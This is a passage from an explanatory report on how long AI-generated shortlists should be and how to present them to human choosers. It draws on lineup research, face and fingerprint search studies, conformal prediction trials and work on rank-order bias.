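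Wixted and Mickes argue that theoretical measures such as d′ are for testing explanations, and that practical decisions should rest on how well people sort the cases. For an AI shortlist, a designer should therefore count correct picks and all wrong picks at each length. A finding that d′ doesn't change with length is useful mainly because the designer can then predict those counts with the formula. The counts can still get worse as the list gets longer.

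### Effective size

Some candidates are so implausible that nobody would choose them, and adding these to a list hardly changes the chooser's task. Effective size measures how many options are plausible. Lineup researchers usually estimate it from the choices people make when the culprit is absent. In a common version by the psychologist Colin Tredoux, it is

effective size = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

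where each p is one member's share of the picks. If six people share the picks equally, the effective size is 6. If one attracts half of them and the other five attract 10% each, it is 1 / (0.25 + 0.05), or about 3.3.

In *Eyewitness Lineup Identity (ELI) database*, Fitzgerald, Rubínová and colleagues (2025) measured effective size while testing a collection of crime videos and photographs on 1,584 students. Lineups of 6, 9 and 12 had average effective sizes of 4.00, 5.27 and 6.62. Doubling the lineup from 6 to 12 added fewer than three plausible options. Different participants had seen different culprits, so their picks may have been more spread out than those of witnesses to a single crime, and effective sizes in an ordinary case could be smaller.

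In these lineups, the effect of size also depended on the measure. The share of all decisions that were correct, including correct rejections, fell from 65.8% with 6 people to 60.5% with 9 and 56.2% with 12. But when people picked the suspect, the estimated chance that the suspect was guilty did not differ significantly between sizes (92.3%, 93.4% and 94.7%). That estimate divides the wrong picks from culprit-absent lineups by the number of people in the lineup. The share of correct decisions is the better guide for an AI shortlist.

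Most of the drop in accuracy between 6-person and 9-person lineups came from lineups without the culprit, where the share of wrong picks rose from 29.1% to 38.8%. When the culprit was present, correct picks fell only from 60.7% to 59.9%. This loss is smaller than the formula would predict for three equally plausible additions, perhaps partly because effective size rose only modestly. A designer who has measured effective size can use it in place of m for a rough estimate, though the formula was not derived for options that differ in plausibility.

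An AI shortlist can have a low effective size for different reasons. The AI may have run out of good candidates, so the extra ones add little coverage and take time to read. Or people may be dismissing candidates too quickly, including right ones. Designers can tell these cases apart by checking how often people pick the right answer when it appears low on the list. How similar the candidates should be is a separate decision, but designers need to know whether a list of eight offers eight real choices or three.

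### Lists of a hundred faces

In face search, software selects candidate photographs for a reviewer to compare with a target. Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, varied the number of candidates, up to 100, and tested inexperienced reviewers in the first experiment and experienced ones in the second. In both groups, lists of 100 led to fewer correct matches, more false ones, lower confidence and slower responses.

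The response times suggest that the errors arose from guessing. Reviewers who answered correctly tended to do so quickly, and those who had searched without success tended to guess. A long list may therefore do more harm than the formula implies, because the formula assumes that people consider every candidate and always choose the best. Someone who has looked through 80 faces without finding a match may settle for one they would have found unconvincing at the start. A time limit, or a clear way to report that no match was found, might make this less likely.

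Face search software has improved since those experiments, which weakens the case for long lists. Machine Design, a trade magazine, reported that only 0.2% of searches failed in a 2018 test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public tests. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reports that by February 2023, software from the company Idemia correctly matched 99.88% of faces in a test using 12 million mugshots. At these rates, a longer list can recover very few missed matches. It may still help with photographs taken from the side or with a poor camera, which are harder to match.

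In iris recognition, showing more candidates can add very few correct matches. In NIST results from May 2026, one algorithm searched a database of 500,000 people. When the person was in the database, the algorithm missed them in 0.37% of searches if it returned one candidate, 0.32% if it returned ten and 0.26% if it returned a hundred. Going from one candidate to a hundred therefore recovers 11 matches in every 10,000 of these searches. If the reviewer wrongly passed over the right candidate in even 0.2% of cases, choosing from the longer list would be less accurate than accepting the software's first choice.

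Some searches now use a score threshold instead of a set number of candidates. In a 2025 presentation, Patrick Grother of NIST described two policies for a human reviewer, who examines either up to eight candidates or only those that score above a threshold. Under the second policy, the length of the list varies from case to case. The Heyer experiments remain relevant to both policies because they measured how well people search a list, and better software does not improve that ability.

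### Picking a fixed length

To choose one length for all cases, a designer first needs a set of typical cases with known answers. Running the AI on them and recording the rank of the right answer gives coverage at every length. NIST calls this the hit rate when it tests recognition software. The rank-10 hit rate, for example, is the share of searches that return the correct person among the first ten candidates. If coverage is 88% at five candidates and 89% at ten, the extra five can add at most one percentage point to final accuracy, and only if they cause no errors. Lengths beyond the point where coverage levels off are seldom worth testing on people.

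The next step is to measure selection accuracy at two or three of the remaining lengths. Each case should appear at every length, but to different people, so that nobody sees the same case twice and no length gets more of the hard cases. The test should also include cases in which the AI missed the right answer, in the same proportion as in real use. Otherwise it will not show how often a longer list leads people to pick a wrong candidate. The people choosing should have the same tools and time as they would on the job.

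If accuracy is near 60%, a designer needs about 1,500 independent picks at each list length for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. The formula can reduce the number of lengths to test. For example, if people choose correctly from 70% of four-candidate lists that contain the right answer, their d′ is about 1.5, and the formula predicts 55% accuracy with eight candidates. Testing a second length shows whether to trust such predictions. Accuracy of 65% with eight candidates would suggest that the added candidates are less plausible than the first four, while 45% would suggest that people are tiring or not reading to the end.

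For each list length, final accuracy is coverage multiplied by selection accuracy, plus the share of cases in which choosers find the correct answer outside the list. The comparison should include a list of one, which is the AI's own first choice. If wrong picks do more harm than rejections, the designer should subtract a penalty for each wrong pick. Suppose four candidates lead to 60% correct picks, 20% wrong picks and 20% rejections, while eight lead to 64% correct picks, 30% wrong picks and 6% rejections. If a wrong pick cancels half the benefit of a correct one, four candidates score 50 (60 − 10) and eight score 49 (64 − 15). When two lengths score this close, the shorter list is better because it takes less time to review.

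The best list length will change when the AI or the people choosing change. A more accurate AI puts more right answers in first or second place, which favours a shorter list, while better tools for checking candidates favour a longer one. Recomputing coverage after each model update requires no new human picks. But if the new model's wrong answers are more convincing, the old figure for selection accuracy no longer applies, and people have to be tested again.

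## Letting the length of the list follow the AI's confidence

A fixed list length is a compromise between easy cases, where the AI's first choice is nearly always right and extra candidates only hinder the person choosing, and hard cases, where the right answer may be in fourth or fifth place. An AI that could distinguish them could return one candidate for the easy cases and several for the hard ones. The best-known way to do this is conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns any classifier's probabilities into prediction sets that contain the right label at a chosen rate.

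### How conformal prediction sets the length

The designer first chooses an error rate, α, which is the share of lists that may lack the right answer. Suppose α is 20% and the classifier names the animal in a photograph.

1. Score a calibration sample, which is a set of cases with known answers that played no part in training the classifier. The score is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the right label, so a high score means that it did badly. Suppose nine photographs score 0.03, 0.07, 0.10, 0.16, 0.24, 0.35, 0.52, 0.70 and 0.88.
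2. Take one of these scores as the threshold. Counting from the lowest, it is the score in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of calibration cases. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.70.
3. For each new photograph, score every label in the same way and keep those at or below the threshold. A threshold of 0.70 keeps every label with a probability of at least 30%.

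| New photograph | Cat | Dog | Bear | Elephant | List shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 91% | 5% | 3% | 1% | Cat |
| Second | 12% | 45% | 38% | 5% | Dog, bear |
| Third | 28% | 26% | 24% | 22% | Empty |

The third list is empty because no label reaches 30%. A designer can let the person choose from all the labels in such cases.

The method works because, if the new photograph comes from the same source as the other nine, the score of its right label is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the right label passes the threshold. This holds for any classifier, even one whose probabilities are far from the true frequencies. A poor classifier still reaches the chosen coverage but needs longer lists.

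### What the guarantee covers

The 80% is an average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, each with a fresh calibration sample. A designer has only one sample, which may give too strict a threshold by chance. With nine calibration cases, there is about a one in five chance that the real coverage is below 70%. With 999 cases, the real coverage is within about 2.5 percentage points of 80% for 95% of samples. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that because the guarantee formally holds for a sample of any size, it may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on samples that are too small.

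The guarantee is also an average over cases. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that applied papers sometimes mistakenly describe the guarantee as a personalized measure of uncertainty. An individual list from a method with 95% coverage does not necessarily have a 95% chance of containing the answer, and coverage may be much lower for some kinds of case than for others. If a disease affects 1% of patients, a method could leave it off every list and still reach 95% coverage overall.

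Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, study this problem using photographs of plants and animals. Most of the threatened plants in their data have few photographs, so a standard method tends to miss species that botanists may most want to find. Setting a separate threshold for each species solves this but makes the lists very long. With an error rate of 10%, for example, a species with fewer than nine calibration photographs has no usable threshold, so it goes on every list. As a compromise, Ding and colleagues propose dividing each species' probability by how common the species is, or using a threshold between the species' own and the one shared by all species.

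Coverage can also be lower on the cases that people see. Software can accept the candidate when a list has only one, and pass only the longer lists to a person. Suppose that coverage is 90% overall and 70% of lists have a single candidate, which is right 97% of the time. Coverage on the remaining lists is then about 74%. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* makes the same point about medical AI and calls for a separate guarantee for the patients a model refers to a clinician.

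### Variable lists against fixed lists of three

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), Cresswell, Sui and colleagues ran a preregistered trial in which 450 people each did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, labeling the emotion in a Reddit comment, or saying what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. For each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw the model's top three labels and 50 saw a conformal prediction set. The researchers calibrated the sets to miss the right label as often as the lists of three did. They told participants this rate but hid the model's ranking and probabilities, and let them choose labels that were not on the list.

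The table gives the effects as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' average accuracy divided by the standard deviation among individuals.

| Task | Average length of variable list | Coverage, fixed and variable | Variable lists over fixed (d) | Variable lists over no help (d) | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.68 | 95.0% and 94.1% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 83.3% |
| Emotions | 2.49 | 94.4% and 91.8% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 67.2% |
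| Names | 1.82 | 98.3% and 98.2% | 0.7 | 1.0 | 91.1% |

People did significantly better with variable lists than with fixed ones on all three tasks. On emotions, for example, they were right 59.1% of the time with variable lists and 55.4% with fixed ones. Coverage was slightly lower for the variable lists, so the improvement must have come from better picks.

The trial cannot show why people picked better, because variable lists are shorter on average than fixed ones and their length also indicates which cases are difficult for the model. The formula for picking the strongest of several options suggests that shortness alone could have a large effect. Suppose that coverage is 95% and the chooser has a d′ of 1.5. If every list has three candidates, final accuracy is about 73%. If 60% of lists have one candidate, 20% have two and 20% have four, it is about 87%, even if the chooser learns nothing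 from the length. The real difference should be smaller because, when the model is confident, the second and third labels on a fixed list are often easy to dismiss.

A follow-up experiment also suggests that list length matters. Cresswell and colleagues gave 50 more people the emotion task with a less efficient version of the method, which raised the average length from 2.49 to 2.77 labels. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. People did about equally well with both versions on lists of the same length, but the less efficient version produced fewer lists with a single label. This evidence is weak because the fall is little more than its standard error of about 1.8 points and the follow-up was not part of the preregistered plan. A better test would add a group that sees lists of fixed length, with a warning on cases that are difficult for the model.

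The trial also did not include a group that saw only the model's first choice. On emotions and names, the model alone was more accurate than the people it assisted, by about 8 points for emotions. The model may have had an advantage there, because its developers had trained it on labels from the same collection, while participants had only 20 practice examples. Still, accepting the model's first choice every time would have produced the most accurate labels on those two tasks. On objects, even unaided people did better than the model, and variable lists improved their accuracy further.

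Cresswell and colleagues also compared two models on the object task, one right 61.1% of the time and the other 83.3%. The stronger model helped people with variable lists much more than people with fixed ones. With that model, more of the variable lists had a single label, while the fixed lists still had three however confident the model was.

### Finding the threshold that suits the chooser

Conformal prediction lets a designer choose the level of coverage, but it doesn't show which level makes people most accurate. Eleni Straitouri and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez address this in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*. They used 1,200 photographs of 16 kinds of animal, vehicle and household object, all distorted with visual noise. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time and the classifier 84.8%. For each photograph, they tested every list that any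 threshold could produce, collecting 194,407 picks from 2,751 people.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez showed people the same photographs with lists of different lengths, so the effect of length can be separated from that of difficulty. In the Cresswell trial, by contrast, the variable-length lists were longer for harder cases. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez looked only at lists that contained the right label and grouped the photographs by difficulty. Accuracy fell as lists got longer on the harder photographs, but people were almost always right on the easiest ones, whatever the length.

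The study's calibration sample of 120 photographs allows up to 120 different thresholds, and testing each one separately would take a great many picks. The search method instead starts with the middle threshold and works out from one person's pick what would have happened with others:

- If the pick is right, the person would also have been right with any shorter list that still contained the right label, and wrong with any list too short to contain it.
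- If the pick is wrong although the right label was on the list, the person would also have been wrong with any longer list.
- If the right label was missing, the person would also have been wrong with any shorter list.

Each pick therefore gives a result for at least about half of the thresholds. The method then tries the middle threshold of the remaining half on a new photograph, and after about seven picks it has a result for all 120. It repeats this and drops any threshold that is clearly worse than another. After t picks, the expected number of correct picks lost by trying poor thresholds is at most of the order of √(t log m log T), where m is the number of thresholds and T is the planned number of picks. The corresponding bound for a standard search that tests every threshold is √(m t log T), which is much larger when there are many thresholds.

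These inferences assume that adding wrong labels to a list never helps someone find the right one. No experiment can check this directly, because a person who has already judged a photograph with one list can't judge it afresh with another. When Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez scrambled their data to break the assumption on every photograph, their best-performing search still chose a threshold that gave accuracy only 3.8% below the best possible. The assumption is less likely to hold for programs or essays, where reading a second wrong answer may help a reviewer see what is wrong with the first.

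### Whether to allow answers from outside the list

In the same study, some people had to choose from the list, while others could also select "Other" and give any label. The first group was more accurate at every threshold that gave competitive results, even though they were bound to be wrong whenever the list lacked the right label, including when they would have been right alone.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez attribute the result to the pattern mentioned earlier, that people with the extra option missed listed answers more often than they found unlisted ones. But those misses include wrong picks from the list, which the strict rule does not prevent. The relevant figure is how often people reject a right answer on the list for a wrong one outside it. If coverage is 95% and a person can find half of the missing answers, the freedom to look elsewhere adds 2.5 percentage points to accuracy.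 This gain disappears if the person makes this mistake in only 2.6% of the cases where the right answer is listed.

The strict rule is therefore best when coverage is high and choosers are unlikely to find a missing answer. But the trivia teams described earlier received suggestions that lacked the right answer more often, and the players could often supply an answer of their own.

### Choosing moves in a wildfire game

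*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) applied the strict rule to a series of linked decisions. In the experiment, 1,600 people each played ten games in which they fought a fire on a map of 100 squares. On each turn, the player put out one burning square, and the fire then spread at random from the others. An AI agent scored the possible moves from 0 to 1, and players could choose only moves that scored within a margin, ε, of the best. When ε is 0, the AI effectively makes every decision, and when it is 1, the player can make any move. The method has no coverage guarantee because no single move is known to be right.

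At the best setting, with ε at about 0.1, players scored 29.65% better than people playing without help and 2.31% better than the AI playing alone. The score depended almost entirely on how many squares caught fire. The AI was much better at the game than unaided people, but the narrow margin probably kept players' choices from lowering its score, because it left them only moves that the AI rated almost equally, so a poor choice did little harm.

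The gain over the AI is small, and the researchers seem to have measured it on the same games they used to find the best setting, which would tend to exaggerate it. The game is also simple. But the method's settings range from the AI deciding alone to the person deciding alone, so if a designer tests the whole range on enough cases, the best setting should be at least as good on average as either the AI or the person alone.

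### What a chooser should do with a prediction set

None of these trials shows how best to use a list, and Hullman and colleagues argue that the best use is not well defined. Someone who has an accurate probability for each label and no other information about the case can work out which action has the best expected result. A prediction set doesn't include the probability of each label in it, so the best response depends on what the person already knows and which errors they most want to avoid.

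To adapt one of their examples, suppose that half of a doctor's patients with certain symptoms have condition A, a third have B and a sixth have C. For one such patient, an AI with 95% coverage returns a set containing only B and C. The doctor could reasonably respond in several ways:

- Divide the 95% between B and C according to how common they are, which gives B 63%, C 32% and A the remaining 5%. The doctor then diagnoses B.
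- Use the set only to narrow the options, treat B and C as equally likely, and choose between them on other grounds.
- Prepare for whichever of the two would do more harm if missed, which may be C.

The first response misreads the guarantee, which is an average over many lists, by applying it to a single list. To do better, the doctor would need to know how often each condition turned out to be right when the AI returned this particular list, which few doctors would know. The third response is the most cautious. Hullman and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Kiyani and colleagues that it is the best policy for someone who has only the list and wants to limit how bad the worst outcome can be. In studies they review, some people labelling images made up their minds before checking the list, while others read the list first. Some clinicians used lists to rule out conditions that would make a treatment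 dangerous.

Hullman and colleagues also argue that prediction sets can help only people who partly understand how the evidence relates to the outcome. Someone who understood this fully would learn nothing from the set, and someone who didn't understand it at all shouldn't be making the decision. How much a set helps the people in between depends on what they know that the AI doesn't.

This criticism does not refute the gains in the trials, but it is a good reason not to assume they will carry over to other settings. A threshold that suits online workers naming distorted photographs may not suit doctors, who have different knowledge and for whom some errors are much worse than others. Hullman and colleagues warn against using any single experiment to decide which level of coverage is best for people in general.

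### Evidence from doctors

*Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation* (Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant trial with experts. In it, 62 cardiologists interpreted recordings of the heart's electrical activity. One group received a single suggested diagnosis and the other received a set. The sets significantly improved accuracy, especially on complex cases (d = 0.53) and for cardiologists with less than ten years' experience (d = 0.67). The Cresswell trial lacked this comparison with a single suggestion. However, researchers simulated the AI system (a "Wizard-of-Oz" design), so the trial is better evidence about how to present advice than about how accurate doctors would be with a working system.

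A much smaller study suggests that telling experts about uncertainty is not enough to keep them from accepting wrong predictions. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw images of blood cells, each with a model's prediction and an uncertainty score but no alternatives. They agreed with the prediction in 12 of the 30 responses where it was wrong. The study did not test lists, so it cannot show whether showing alternatives would have helped.

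Other medical studies have examined prediction sets without testing how doctors choose from them. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) reports that when cancer models gave the wrong first answer, the prediction set contained the right one 79.7% of the time. Doctors who had to choose from these sets could therefore correct at most about four in five of the models' errors, and they might also reject some of the models' right answers. Sometimes it is best to order another test before choosing, as with one breast cancer patient whose set left open the status of HER2, a protein that affects treatment.

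*Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets with the labels that several experts gave the same images. The sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones too, so a set's length is a poor guide to how many diagnoses a doctor should seriously consider.

### Language-model answers

The study by Xu and colleagues described earlier comes close to testing this approach on language-model answers, because it showed people two candidates only on questions where the model had low confidence. Across the full range of questions, however, the model's confidence was distributed similarly for right and wrong answers, which shows how the approach can fail. Accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3% when confidence was used to choose between the model's answer and an unaided person's. The possible gain was also small, because people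 were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions.

If an AI's confidence poorly predicts its errors, varying the length of its lists with that confidence will produce short lists for many questions it gets wrong. Asking for higher coverage would then lengthen the lists for both easy and hard questions. Before using variable lists, a designer should check that the AI's first choice is right much more often when the list is short than when it is long.

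Best-of-n review needs a further change to the method, because programs and essays do not come from a fixed set of labels. A designer could use conformal prediction to filter the n answers, setting the threshold so that at least one right answer remains in, say, 95% of the cases where the model produced one. The guarantee would not cover cases where all n answers are wrong.

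## Putting the candidates in order and showing scores

An AI that draws up a shortlist usually has a ranking of the candidates and a score for each one. A designer can show both, show the order without the scores, or hide both and shuffle the list. Showing the ranking saves time because the chooser sees the most likely candidate first. But it also gives the chooser a reason to favour that candidate before examining it, and this anchoring can make a person and an AI together less accurate than the AI alone.

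### How order changes a pick

The same person may pick differently from the same candidates in a different order, for any of these reasons:

- People inspect early candidates more closely, so they miss a right answer near the bottom that they would have recognized at the top.
- People take a high rank as evidence, so they prefer the top candidate even when they have looked at all of them with equal care.
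- People stop at the first candidate that seems good enough, so they never see a better one further down.

Early stopping can have a large effect even on someone who knows nothing about the AI's ranking. Suppose a chooser with a d′ of 1.5 views six candidates one at a time and accepts the first whose impression is stronger than 1.5. The right candidate passes that threshold half the time, and each wrong one passes it 6.7% of the time. The chooser picks the right candidate 50% of the time if it comes first, but only 35% of the time if it comes last, because the chooser may already have accepted one of the five wrong candidates.

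Designers need to know which of these effects is occurring, because the remedies differ. Shuffling the candidates prevents people from using rank as evidence, but they may still skim the later candidates or stop early, and shuffling puts the right answer among those later candidates more often. Requiring a judgement on every candidate makes people look at the whole list, but they can still see which one the AI ranked highest.

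### When the AI's ranking deserves weight

Someone who ignores an accurate ranking loses useful information. How much weight to give the ranking depends on how often it is right and on whether the AI and the chooser make different mistakes.

Suppose an officer compares two photographs and sees a resemblance that is ten times as likely if they show the same person as if they do not. The software's score, taken alone, is equally strong evidence. If the officer's errors and the software's are unrelated, the two findings together are 100 times as likely for a true match. If the two always make the same errors, the score only repeats what the officer has already seen, and the figure stays at 10. For normally distributed impressions of equal quality, the general formula is

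combined strength = (10 × 10)^(1/(1 + ρ))

where ρ is the correlation between the errors. When ρ is 0.5, the combined strength is about 22. An officer who multiplies the two findings to get 100 is counting part of the same evidence twice.

A correlation of about 0.5 is realistic for faces. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024), 111 people rated the similarity of pairs of photographs. For pairs that showed the same person, their average ratings had a correlation of 0.54 with the software's scores. A single officer's ratings would correlate less strongly with the scores, because they contain more random error than an average does.

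People can also count the same evidence twice after the decision. A colleague or a court that hears about both the AI's ranking and the examiner's conclusion may treat them as independent findings, even when the examiner relied on the ranking to reach that conclusion.

A high rank may also mean less than it seems, because some candidate has to come first even when the right one is missing. Automated fingerprint identification systems (AFIS) search databases for the prints most similar to a mark from a crime scene. According to the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2017), these systems were not designed to determine whether a mark and a print came from the same finger, or how strong the evidence for that is.

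The gap between candidates' scores can be more informative than their order. *Next Generation Identification system* (Tom, Knorr and Davis, 2022) reports tests of the FBI's fingerprint search. The top candidate's lead over the runner-up was the best indicator that it was the right one. When that lead was 1,200 points or more, the top candidate was a true match in 99.3% of trials. The percentage would be lower in searches where the database is less likely to contain the right person, but a lead this large still deserves much more weight than first place alone.

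### Moving the right fingerprint within the list

*Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011) reports the most direct test of order. As part of their normal casework, 23 fingerprint examiners received 3,680 AFIS lists, which required 15 comparisons per list, or 55,200 in total. Some lists contained the matching print, which the researchers placed first, close to first, close to last, or last.

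The position of the matching print affected how often examiners missed it, either by wrongly excluding it or by calling the comparison inconclusive. Examiners spent more time on the first print on the list and were more likely to declare it a match, whether or not it was. False identifications were more common near the top of the list, even when the true match was further down.

These results fit all three effects of order. Less time on the lower candidates suggests uneven inspection, while wrongly picking a candidate listed above the true match could come from stopping early or from trusting the rank. The scores had no detectable effect on the examiners, which is some evidence that they were not deferring to the software. Examiners who trusted its judgement should have responded to the scores as well as the order, unless they paid attention only to the order. The large number of comparisons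 makes the averages for these 23 people fairly precise, but it is weaker evidence of how much examiners elsewhere would vary.

Hurried inspection probably explains only a minority of misses. *Characterizing missed identifications and errors in latent fingerprint comparisons using eye-tracking data* looks at pairs of prints from the same finger. In 39 comparisons, examiners either took less than 20 seconds or spent less than 15% of their time on detailed comparison, and they missed the match every time. The researchers chose these limits because they had seen no correct identifications below them, which partly explains the 100% miss rate. These comparisons account for only 9% of all the misses, which suggests that forcing people to spend more time on the lower-ranked candidates would prevent only some errors.

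Better search software may make the problem worse. Gibb and Riemen (2023) warn in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* that if 95% of matches come first on the list, examiners may pay less attention to the other candidates or skip them. This is reasonable, because nearly all the later comparisons find no match, but it makes examiners more likely to miss the other 5% of matches. Misses are already the more common error. In an FBI study that Gibb and Riemen cite, examiners missed 7.5% of true matches and wrongly declared a match in only 0.1% of comparisons between prints from different people.

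### Random scores beside three faces

Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, tested whether scores affect people with no expertise. They showed 149 adults a security-camera image of an armed robber and three photographs of similar-looking men, none of whom was the robber. Each photograph came with a confidence score of 98, 90 or 84, supposedly from face recognition software. In fact, the researchers had assigned the scores at random.

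| Score shown | Average similarity rating (1 to 7) | Share of identifications |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

The scores seem to have changed how similar the faces looked to people, but not whom they identified. Of the participants, 110 picked one of the three men, and their picks were almost evenly divided. Another 37 said none of the men was the robber, and two did not answer.

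The faces came in random order, but the first always had a score of 98, the second 90 and the third 84, so the difference in ratings could come from the score, the position or both. A high score and first place should both have favoured the same face, yet identifications were split evenly, so neither seems to have had a large effect when people could see three faces on one page. With only 110 picks, though, the true share for the top face could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 43%.

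Many participants may not have taken in the scores. In a check at the end, they judged whether six statements about the candidates were true, and only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two errors. The same people did respond to background information in a second task with different faces. The man with a supposed record of similar crimes received 51.2% of the identifications, compared with 26.2% for a man who was supposedly in prison at the time and 22.6% for one who had supposedly served in the military. The researchers randomized this information separately from position, so the second task provides better evidence of bias than the score task. Stewart and Kukucka suggest that a story may influence people more than a number does, or that the second task was harder because most participants were white and the faces were Black.

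### A bare verdict or a similarity score

Some systems show only whether the software classifies two photographs as a match. Mueller and colleagues compared this with showing a similarity score, using single pairs of faces instead of lists. Participants judged 160 pairs, of which only 16 showed different people. They rated each pair on a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same", then rated it again after seeing the software's output. In one experiment, 54 people saw a score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for a match. In the other, 56 people saw only "match" or "mismatch".

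Bare verdicts and scores improved people's ability to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones by about the same amount. But people who saw bare verdicts were more willing to say "match", so they made more errors on pairs that showed different people. Their confidence also rose by about the same amount whether the pair was easy or difficult for the software. People who saw scores changed their confidence less when the score was close to the threshold.

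The software was right about every pair, so the study cannot show whether scores help people catch its mistakes. Participants could have scored 100% by following it, but none did, although they knew it had been over 99.9% accurate in similar tests. The researchers ran the two experiments one after the other instead of assigning people to them at random, so some of the difference between the groups may have existed beforehand. Mueller and colleagues describe an earlier study by Carragher and Hancock that found no benefit from adding a score to the verdict, but its participants could answer only "same" or "different" and could not say how confident they were.

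A ranked list without scores has a similar weakness to a bare verdict, because the chooser sees which candidate the AI prefers but not by how much. If a designer shows the order anyway, adding the scores could help people see when to rely on their own judgement, though none of these studies tested this on a list.

### Candidates together or one at a time

Police can show a witness all the photographs together (a simultaneous lineup) or one after another (a sequential lineup). In the usual sequential procedure, the witness says yes or no to each photograph before seeing the next, cannot go back, and does not know how many there are. The psychologists Rod Lindsay and Gary Wells proposed it in 1985 to discourage witnesses from comparing the photographs and picking whoever looks most like the culprit.

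Steblay (2012), in *Reduction of False Convictions through Improved Identification Procedures*, combined 72 comparisons of the two procedures, with 13,143 participants.

| | Simultaneous | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the culprit when present | 52% | 38% |
| Picked a filler when culprit present | 24% | 24% |
| Picked anyone when culprit absent | 57% | 36% |

Witnesses made far fewer false identifications with sequential lineups, but they also identified fewer culprits. Steblay argues that the trade-off is worthwhile. In the 27 published tests with the most complete designs, the ratio of culprit identifications to innocent-suspect identifications was 7.72 for sequential lineups and 5.78 for simultaneous ones.

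Critics replied that the procedure had only made witnesses more cautious. Meissner (2005), in *Eyewitness decisions in simultaneous and sequential lineups*, tested this by having 96 students study eight faces and then judge 16 lineups each. Correct identifications fell from 57% with simultaneous lineups to 45% with sequential ones, and false identifications fell from 42% to 29%. Discriminability was practically the same, at 0.60 and 0.61, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The measure could detect a real improvement, because it rose from 0.49 to 0.72 when students saw the faces twice before the test. In another experiment, students became more cautious and slightly more accurate when they were told to say yes only if they were completely confident. Designers may therefore be able to make people more cautious by instructing them to be.

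Rotello and Chen (2016), in *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions*, object that the ratio Steblay used can rise just because witnesses become more cautious, and recommend ROC curves instead. Laura Mickes, Heather Flowe and John Wixted drew such curves in 2012 and concluded that the sequential procedure was the worse of the two. Kaesler and colleagues later fitted signal detection models to many experiments of the same kind and found that witnesses were more cautious with sequential lineups, but that there was little or no difference in d′.

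Steblay's averages suggest the same. If every lineup has six equally plausible faces and a sequential witness's first yes is final, the full set of tests gives a d′ of about 1.44 for simultaneous lineups and 1.35 for sequential ones. The subset of 27 more complete tests gives 1.47 and 1.57. The difference is small, and it favors simultaneous lineups in the full set but sequential ones in the subset. In both sets, the threshold for picking someone is more than 0.3 higher in sequential lineups.

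Even with equal d′, sequential lineups are less accurate than simultaneous ones, because a witness who sees one face at a time and stops at the first yes may pick a filler before seeing the culprit. If d′ and the threshold are both 1.5, witnesses using either procedure wrongly pick someone from 34% of six-person lineups without the culprit. When the culprit is present, witnesses pick him 45% of the time in simultaneous lineups and 42% of the time in sequential ones. The sequential figure is an average over his possible positions, and ranges from 50% when he comes first to 35% when he comes last.

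Steblay recommends showing witnesses the whole series even after they pick someone. This avoids the problem of the suspect's position if witnesses may change their choice. In the more complete tests that did this, the rate of culprit identifications was 5 percentage points higher with the simultaneous procedure than with the sequential one, compared with 8 points higher across all the more complete tests.

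Whether the extra caution is worthwhile for an AI shortlist depends largely on coverage. At the rates in the table, sequential viewing loses 14 correct picks per 100 lists that contain the answer and prevents 21 wrong picks per 100 lists that do not. At 50% coverage, this improves the overall result if a wrong pick does more than two-thirds as much harm as a correct pick does good. At 90% coverage, a wrong pick must do more than six times as much harm as a correct pick does good. These rates come from eyewitnesses, and choosers who can check the evidence directly may lose fewer correct picks.

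### Shuffling, hiding and delaying the ranking

Shuffling the list removes rank as a source of bias only if the scores are hidden too, because people can use visible scores to work out the original order. Gibb and Riemen report that the Dutch national police were considering both steps for fingerprint searches, but say the effects need more research.

The main drawback of shuffling is that it moves the most likely candidate away from the top. If 95% of matches come first in a ranked list of 15 and the rest are spread evenly over the other places, an examiner working down the list reaches the match after 1.4 comparisons on average, compared with eight if the list is shuffled. Shuffling could also reduce accuracy. With the same list, if shuffling cut the miss rate among lower-ranked matches by 10 percentage points, the overall miss rate would fall by half a point. A rise of slightly more than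 half a point in the miss rate among top-ranked matches would cancel that gain.

Shuffling the answers doesn't prevent every kind of influence either. In the committees that Shi and colleagues studied, people saw the AI's answers in random order but still tended to miss the right one when the AI's first choice was wrong, perhaps because of the rationale beside each answer.

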